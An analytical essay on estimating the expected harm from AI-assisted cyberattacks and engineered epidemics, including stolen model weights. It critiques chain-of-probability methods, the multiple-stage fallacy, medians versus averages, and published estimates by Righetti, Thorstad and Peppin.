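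Halstead and Righetti compare a baseline with a scenario in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months. In their model, the expected damage from the year's first major worm rises by roughly $1–10 billion. They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, with 17 to 21 people in each round. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of an attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

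The survey's answers imply expected damage of at least $2 billion a year without further AI progress. By comparison, WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, or about $0.4 billion a year over the 26 years from 1998 to 2023, not counting other worms. The respondents may be giving weight to an attack worse than any so far, since a 1 percent yearly chance of a $100 billion worm would add $1 billion a year, or they may be too pessimistic. There have been too few large attacks to tell which explanation is right.

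Respondents' overall estimates agreed to within an order of magnitude, but their estimates for individual links did not. They differed sharply over how willing states are to release such worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. Because the overall estimate multiplies the estimates for each link, some of these differences cancelled out. A second survey with slightly different respondents could therefore give a different total, and even respondents with similar totals would disagree about a policy that acts on one link.

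The median expert in the survey expected the AI capability in the scenario to arrive in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Claude Mythos Preview followed within months of the survey closing in January 2026, and Halstead and Righetti say the forecasts now look conservative. They don't claim that AI has crossed their threshold, because nobody has publicly released a model that capable without strong safeguards, but they find it hard to rule out that such a release would cross it. Someone who stole the weights of a model that capable would have it without those safeguards.

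### Checking a chain before anything happens

Waiting for a disaster is a very slow way to test these estimates. If Righetti is right that capable AI help would raise the chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker to about 1 percent a year, there would still be about an even chance of seeing no such epidemic in 70 years.

Evidence on some individual links accumulates much faster. Laboratories record infections, companies can count attempts to break into their systems, Epoch AI measures how far open models trail closed ones, and trials measure what novices achieve with a model. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, a review of recorded cases, finds a clear but small risk from laboratory accidents and a risk from weapons development that is hard to quantify. The weapons risk depends on intent, the link with the poorest records. Computer worms provide some evidence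 of how people behaved once they had the ability to cause harm. Individual hackers regularly launched worms between 1998 and 2005, when doing so was easier, but there is no comparable record for pandemic weapons.

An estimate's consistency is easier to check than any single link in its chain of inputs. An estimator can convert a rate into the number of events it implies over past decades, or multiply the low and high inputs to see whether they give the published range. They don't for Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower bound. Comparing the result with a second method can also help. DHS ran a simpler scoring exercise alongside its event tree, and it confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the ranking. The ranking therefore didn't depend much on the choice of method, although the same department's judgements probably influenced both exercises.

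When two estimates disagree, it helps to put them in the same units and find the factor on which they differ. Fouchier and his critics differ on the effect of precautions, and Bunn and Mueller differ on the probability that an attempt succeeds. Researchers can study the effect of precautions with records and experiments on human error. To study the probability of success, they would need to test separate stages of an attempt with capable teams. Governments can run such tests but would be unlikely to publish the results.

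Checking the links in a model does not reveal scenarios that the model leaves out. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. An estimate based only on past catastrophes omits the other two groups. The paper proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters assign probabilities and losses to them, repeating the process. A government programme already asks American insurers to do something similar for terrorism, by estimating their losses from an imaginary radioactive bomb in Atlanta. Separating the teams makes sense because people who have just written a vivid story about a stolen model are poorly placed to judge how likely it is.

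## Whether such chains come out too low or too high

One reason to expect a chain estimate to come out too low is that it omits scenarios nobody has imagined. Critics have given several other reasons, and different critics have given about as many for expecting it to come out too high. An estimator can test most of these arguments with simple arithmetic.

### Routes that nobody listed

An attacker usually has more than one way to reach a goal, but an estimator counts only those that come to mind. If an attacker has three independent routes, each with a 5 percent chance of success (invented figures), the total chance is about 14 percent, but an estimator who has thought of only one route will put it at 5 percent. The error is smaller if the routes depend on the same skill or resource.

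People are poor at noticing what a list leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault Trees* (1978) with a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start. Participants who saw a version without several of the main branches put 14 percent of failures under "all other problems", when the answers of those who saw the full diagram implied about 47 percent.

Carpenter and colleagues prove a version of the argument for catastrophes. They compare an analyst who writes and studies scenarios with one who relies on past events and has only a probability π of noticing a given risk that hasn't yet happened. For each such risk, the second analyst's estimate is off on average by

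(π − 1) × λ × ξ

where λ is the number of such catastrophes expected per year and ξ is the average loss from one. Since π is never above 1, the error is never positive. Take a catastrophe with a one in 10,000 chance per year that would kill a million people. An analyst with a 30 percent chance of noticing it (all invented figures) would on average leave out 70 of the 100 expected deaths a year.

The proof measures this error against the scenario writers' own estimate and assumes that their estimate is right on average. Elsewhere in the paper, Carpenter and colleagues drop that assumption and consider anxious writers and underwriters. One exaggerated catastrophe can then push the total past the point at which a regulator would ban a technology, most easily in the early rounds, when few other scenarios dilute it. They expect independent underwriters to correct this if the underwriters' errors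 shrink as the imagined catastrophe grows. They assume that condition holds without testing it, and it is doubtful for pandemics because nobody has experience of the largest ones.

Leaving out routes to harm makes an estimate a lower bound only if the remaining parts are not too high. Righetti's figure for lone attackers is a lower bound on all biological risk only if that figure is not too high. Anterola and colleagues call their cyberattack model conservative about the number of attacks, but add that it isn't conservative in every respect because it already includes an increase in the success rate.

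In the worked example, the state route came to 50 expected deaths per theft, and a proxy route added 100, both from invented inputs. An estimator who had not thought of proxies would have found a third of the total.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes a broader objection, which he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy." He argues that anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, because people don't fully update on the earlier stages when they judge the later ones, hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100 percent, and forget that some stages have alternatives. His best-known example is a forecast by Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee. Silver gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage, or about 2 percent overall,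 but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived four stages is much stronger than one entering the first, so the chance of passing each later stage should be higher. An average of 79 percent per stage would have given Trump about a 25 percent chance overall.

The error from multiplying average probabilities can be very large for rare events. Suppose that one actor in ten has a 73 percent chance of passing each of three steps and that the other nine have a 3 percent chance (invented figures). The average chance is 10 percent at every step, so multiplying the averages gives 0.1 percent. The true share of actors who pass all three steps is 3.9 percent, nearly 40 times as high. If each step's probability is calculated only for actors who passed the earlier steps, the three probabilities are 10, 54 and 72 percent, and their product is 3.9 percent.

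Righetti warned his reviewers about the fallacy and asked them to allow for it. One reviewer said that laboratory and operational success were "too intertwined" to separate. Another objected to the direction of the correction, saying that the person who handles the science may be terrible at keeping a plan secret. If that is common, multiplying averages gives a result that is too high. In another invented example, half of all actors have a 90 percent chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 10 percent chance of staying hidden, and the other half have the reverse. Both averages are 50 percent, so multiplying them gives 25 percent, but only 9 percent of actors would succeed at both.

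The objection is also weaker than its supporters sometimes claim. A list of stages can make safety look unlikely just as easily. If avoiding a disaster for ten years requires ten safeguards to hold, each with a 95 percent chance, the chance that all of them hold is only 60 percent. People also overestimate the probability of long chains when they judge them as a whole, so the common feeling that a chain's result is too low is weak evidence that it is. In an experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, most people preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red to betting on a single draw from a bag that was half red, although the seven draws succeed 48 percent of the time and the single draw 50 percent.

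Inputs can also rise together because of the AI model itself. In Righetti's simulation, raising science graduates' laboratory success to 10 percent left deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their intent to one in a million left deaths below 33,000. Raising both took deaths above 100,000. An estimator who tests one input at a time will miss most of this combined effect, and Righetti warns that neglecting such interactions may lead to a large underestimate.

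If a state can steal a frontier model, an estimator who uses average figures for the later steps will underestimate its ability to complete them. The ability to steal a model is less correlated with the ability to build a weapon than it looks, though, because the intelligence service that steals the model and the scientists who would use it work in different institutions.

### Medians in place of averages

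Expected harm requires averages, but many published estimates give medians. The two differ greatly when a range is lopsided, as it is in the lognormal distribution that Righetti often uses, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. For a 90 percent range from *a* to *b*, the ratio of the average to the median is

e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(*b*/*a*) / 3.29

| Top of the range ÷ bottom | Average ÷ median |
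|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 9 |

Righetti's reviewers gave ranges that spanned about a factor of 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for the deaths per year. The gap between the median and the average therefore grows with each step in the chain.

His baseline of 2,000 deaths a year is close to the 1,500 we get by using medians throughout. Multiplying 0.15 percent by 2.5 million mixes a median with an average, since 2.5 million is the average for a range whose median is 1 million. Fitting a lognormal curve to his 90 percent range for yearly deaths, 146 to 35,000, gives an average four times the median, or about 8,000 deaths.

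The same calculation for his scenario with laboratory and planning help raises deaths from 14,000 to about 58,000. The added deaths rise from 12,000 a year, an eighth of Greenblatt's 100,000, to about 50,000, or half. In the worked example, deaths per theft through the leak route would rise from 400 to about 1,700, and total deaths from 45 to about 175 a year.

The state route has the same problem if its invented inputs are best guesses at the middle of a range. If the three inputs were independent and each had a factor-100 range, the average product would be up to 19 times the product of the medians, which could raise the estimate from 50 deaths per theft to more than 900.

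A median certainly understates this kind of expected value, but the size of the correction is unreliable. On the fitted curve, half of Righetti's average comes from the most extreme 5 percent of his simulated runs, which nobody can check against anything. The six experts' answers show how badly converting medians to averages can go wrong. Their median rises from 5,000 deaths a year without AI help to 7,000 with it, but the averages from the fitted curves fall from about 122,000 to 67,000. That would mean AI help reduces deaths, which the experts did not believe. Their baseline range starts at 58 deaths, and this very low bottom end stretches the fitted curve at the top as well.

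Cutting off the top of the range also lowers the average considerably. Righetti told his reviewers that a lognormal range from 100,000 to 10 million deaths has an average of 2.7 million, which falls to 1.7 million if nothing above 10 million is possible. To show how much the tail matters, he gave an example with a 50 percent chance of 10,000 deaths, a 40 percent chance of 100,000 and a 10 percent chance of 10 million. He put the average at 1.4 million deaths, with two thirds coming from the 10 million outcome. The correct average is 1.05 million, with 96 percent coming from that outcome, so the example supports his warning more strongly than he claimed.

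### The chance that the chain itself is wrong

A very small probability is only as trustworthy as the reasoning behind it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg make this argument in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If A means that the estimator's argument is sound and X is the disaster, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A risk analysis normally reports only P(X given A). When that number is tiny, the second term of the formula can be larger than the first.

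Allowing for mistakes in the chain tends to raise a small probability, because it has much more room to rise than to fall. The state route gave a one in 50,000 chance of an epidemic per theft. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 1 percent chance that the chain is badly wrong and the true probability is one in 500. The combined probability is then about one in 25,000, twice the chain's result. If the true probability in that 1 percent case were instead zero, the combined probability would be only 1 percent below the chain's result.

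American physicists made a mistake of this sort in 1954. They assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would contribute almost nothing, so they expected a yield of about 6 megatons, and the bomb yielded 15. More careful estimates of the other inputs would not have revealed the error.

A serious weakness of the argument is that it requires a probability of the disaster if the chain is wrong, and the estimator has no better source for that than for the chain. Picking one in 500 doubles the estimate, and picking one in 50 raises it elevenfold. The same reasoning would raise any tiny probability, including those of imaginary dangers. Righetti asked reviewers for a final judgement separate from the product of their inputs, so that they could express doubts about the model. That doesn't remove the difficulty, but it lets readers see how far each reviewer departed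 from the chain.

### Vivid stories and double counting

Writing out a chain requires describing how a disaster could happen, and the description can make the disaster seem more likely. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students what share of deaths have natural causes, and the average answer was 58 percent. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73 percent. For unnatural causes the figures were 32 and 53 percent. The separate estimates for natural and unnatural causes total 126 percent, so at least some of them must have been too high.

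People seem especially prone to overestimate a specific cause of harm when that cause is terrorism. In a 1993 study by Eric Johnson and colleagues, people said they would pay about $14 for flight insurance that covered death from terrorism, but only about $12 for insurance that covered death from any cause. Estimators could make the same mistake when they assign separate probabilities to theft, a secret programme, a proxy and a laboratory accident.

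This effect is the opposite of the one in the car experiment, where people gave too little weight to what they couldn't see. Breaking a category into its parts corrects the estimate if people had forgotten some of those parts, but otherwise makes the total too high. An estimator can't tell from the answers alone which has happened, but can check whether the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100 percent.

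Chains also come out too high when they omit an obstacle. One of Righetti's reviewers pointed out that state programmes had needed long development work to turn a pathogen into a weapon. Another noted that most recorded accidental releases have spread very little.

The reviewers' most consequential objection was that some groups of attackers could cause much more harm than others. Righetti gave all three groups the same chance of take-off and the same average deaths. Several reviewers expected biologists to choose and handle a pathogen more competently, and one estimated that they would cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as science graduates. With Righetti's central values, biologists account for 3,000 of the 30,000 or so added deaths a year. If everyone else's epidemics killed a hundredth as many people, the total would fall to about 3,300. The large increase in risk from AI comes from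 novices, so it depends on the assumption that a novice's epidemic is as deadly as an expert's.

An estimator can also count the model's help twice. Righetti's figures already include a doubling of non-biologists' intent. If a second estimator doubled it again, reasoning that news of a theft would attract attackers, the added chance of an attack somewhere in the world would rise from 6.0 to 11.7 percentage points a year. Part of that increase might be real, but only if news of a theft attracted people whom news of the model's abilities had not.

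The availability of easier weapons, another common reason to think the estimates too high, affects how many people try to make a virus but has little effect on the harm per attempt. With Righetti's central values, a science graduate's attempt causes about 1,650 expected deaths without AI help and 18,000 with it, far more than a typical bombing. If the figure for intent comes from past attempts, it already reflects the attraction of easier weapons, so reducing it again for that reason makes the result too low.

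### Thorstad's and Peppin's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad criticises high estimates of biological risk in his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*, mainly the claim that an engineered pandemic could cause human extinction. He argues that to cause extinction, a pathogen would have to spread almost everywhere, kill nearly everyone and defeat every response, and that very few people capable of making one would want that outcome. He also argues that those who publish high probabilities have given little evidence for them, so we should not rely on their numbers.

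His criticism matters because even a small chance of extinction can add more to expected harm than all other outcomes combined. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about one in 30 over the next century. If such a catastrophe killed everyone alive, that would average some 2.8 million deaths a year, about 200 times Righetti's figure with laboratory and planning help. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* instead used a chain and assumed that one pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity. With its yearly probabilities of a pandemic, that adds between about 130 and 6,600 expected deaths a year. Nobody has evidence for the one in 10,000, and a figure ten times higher or lower would be just as defensible.

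Thorstad's arguments are much weaker against epidemics that kill a few million people, which have happened naturally several times in the past 150 years. An estimator who accepts his arguments can therefore exclude extinction and still find a large expected harm. Excluding every epidemic that kills more than 100 million people would lower Righetti's results by roughly a factor of two to six. Righetti's survey respondents, especially the subject experts, were already closer to Thorstad's view than to the historical data, because they thought human-caused epidemics on that scale far less likely than the natural record implies.

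Peppin and colleagues are sceptical of the earlier links. They concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not support the popular concern, because the early studies had found no significant benefit from AI over the internet alone. They recommended that researchers study the whole chain, and stressed that dismissing the risk from future models would be irresponsible.

Their advice about the whole chain is sound, and chain models are meant to follow it. But a result that is not statistically significant is different from a result of zero. The central estimate from the 2025 laboratory trial was also not significant, yet it implied about 1,800 added deaths a year in Righetti's chain. Entering zero would discard the best available guess. Their standard, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, suits a scientific dispute better than a decision about protection, where a 10 percent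 chance of a large effect may be reason enough to act.

Peppin and colleagues also examine specialised AI tools for biology, such as programs that predict the structure of proteins. They find that these tools perform unevenly outside simulations, lack data and require skilled users, so the danger comes mainly from states and other sophisticated actors. That is reassuring for most purposes but less so for stolen weights, because states are the most likely thieves and a state team could use a stolen general model alongside these tools.

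### Direct judgements as a check

Asking people directly for the final probability avoids estimating each stage. The 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues asked for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Righetti says he did not know the survey's median answer when he made his own estimate. The table also includes the final judgements of his eleven reviewers.

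| Estimate | What it covers | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, median | Lone attackers, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| The same, converted to an average | Lone attackers, over 10,000 deaths | 0.35% | 2.6% |
| Eleven reviewers, median | Lone attackers, over 10,000 deaths | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Williams and colleagues, median | All human causes, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | About 2% |

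Righetti considers the survey's figure with AI help the closest to his own scenario. The two cover different sizes of epidemic, but this hardly matters because 95 percent of the epidemics in his range kill more than 100,000 people. A more important difference is that the survey includes laboratory accidents, which he suggests may explain its higher baseline.

If the multiple-stage fallacy had badly affected this chain, its estimate would be far below the direct judgements, and it isn't. A person's single probability should already average over their doubts, so it is better compared with the chain's average. That average is slightly above the survey's estimate, even though the chain covers only one of the causes. The comparison is some evidence that the chain is too high and no evidence that it is too low.

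The two methods are not fully independent, however. Righetti worked on the survey with Williams and used its answers on individual steps when he set his inputs. His reviewers saw the chain's estimate before they gave their final answers. Several of their answers differed from it, but he found the chain a good approximation overall.

A group's median answers to different questions can also be inconsistent with each other. Dividing the six experts' median estimate of deaths by their median chance of an epidemic gives 2.5 million deaths per epidemic without AI help and 1.2 million with it. This could mean that they expected novices to cause smaller epidemics, or that the two medians came from different people. Either way, the lower figure accounts for much of the gap between their estimate of 2,000 added deaths a year and Righetti's 12,000.

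Direct judgements can be wrong too. Most participants in the survey expected AI models to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but Williams and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so in April 2025. The survey's median estimate of 0.3 percent a year can be roughly checked against the historical record. Righetti lists the 1977 "Russian flu" as a possible accidental release, and common estimates put its death toll at about 700,000. The record since 1945 therefore contains one such epidemic in about 80 years if people caused it, and none otherwise. One epidemic would be a rate of 1.2 percent a year, four times the survey's median. But a constant rate of 0.3 percent would give a 21 percent chance of at least one in that time, so neither count shows that the survey was wrong.

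### The balance for a stolen model

We can partly tell the direction of the error for the leak route, because its main input is a published estimate. The 12,000 deaths a year are a median, and the average is about four times as high, so using the average would raise the result. Several other corrections would lower it. Suppose open models already supply 70 percent of the help, and the people a leaked copy reaches account for a tenth of the total risk (both figures are invented). The 1,700 deaths per theft would then fall to about 50, well below the 400 in the worked example. Accounting for the reviewers' doubts about novices would lower the figure further.

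The estimate for the leak route is therefore probably too high, unless the two corrections together come to less than a factor of four. That could happen if the stolen model were well ahead of any open model, such as one that could help design new weapons. The correction for open models would then be small, and the extreme outcomes that Thorstad doubts would account for more of the estimate.

The simple version of the state route leaves out proxies, accidents, the extra time during which a weapon exists, and the possibility that the model itself creates the intent. Including these would raise the estimate, as would accounting for attackers who adapt to defences. The main known correction in the other direction is the comparison with slightly older models, which lowered the estimate from 50 deaths per theft to about 16. Overall, the calculation is probably too low, but three of its inputs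 are invented and have no bias to correct until somebody estimates them by a method that others can check.

The two errors point in opposite directions, so they may partly cancel in the total. The total can then look reasonable even though the split between the routes is badly wrong. The worked example attributed eight ninths of the harm to leaks. A developer who relied on that split would spend its money on stopping criminals and insiders, but the corrections suggest that states account for a larger share of the harm.
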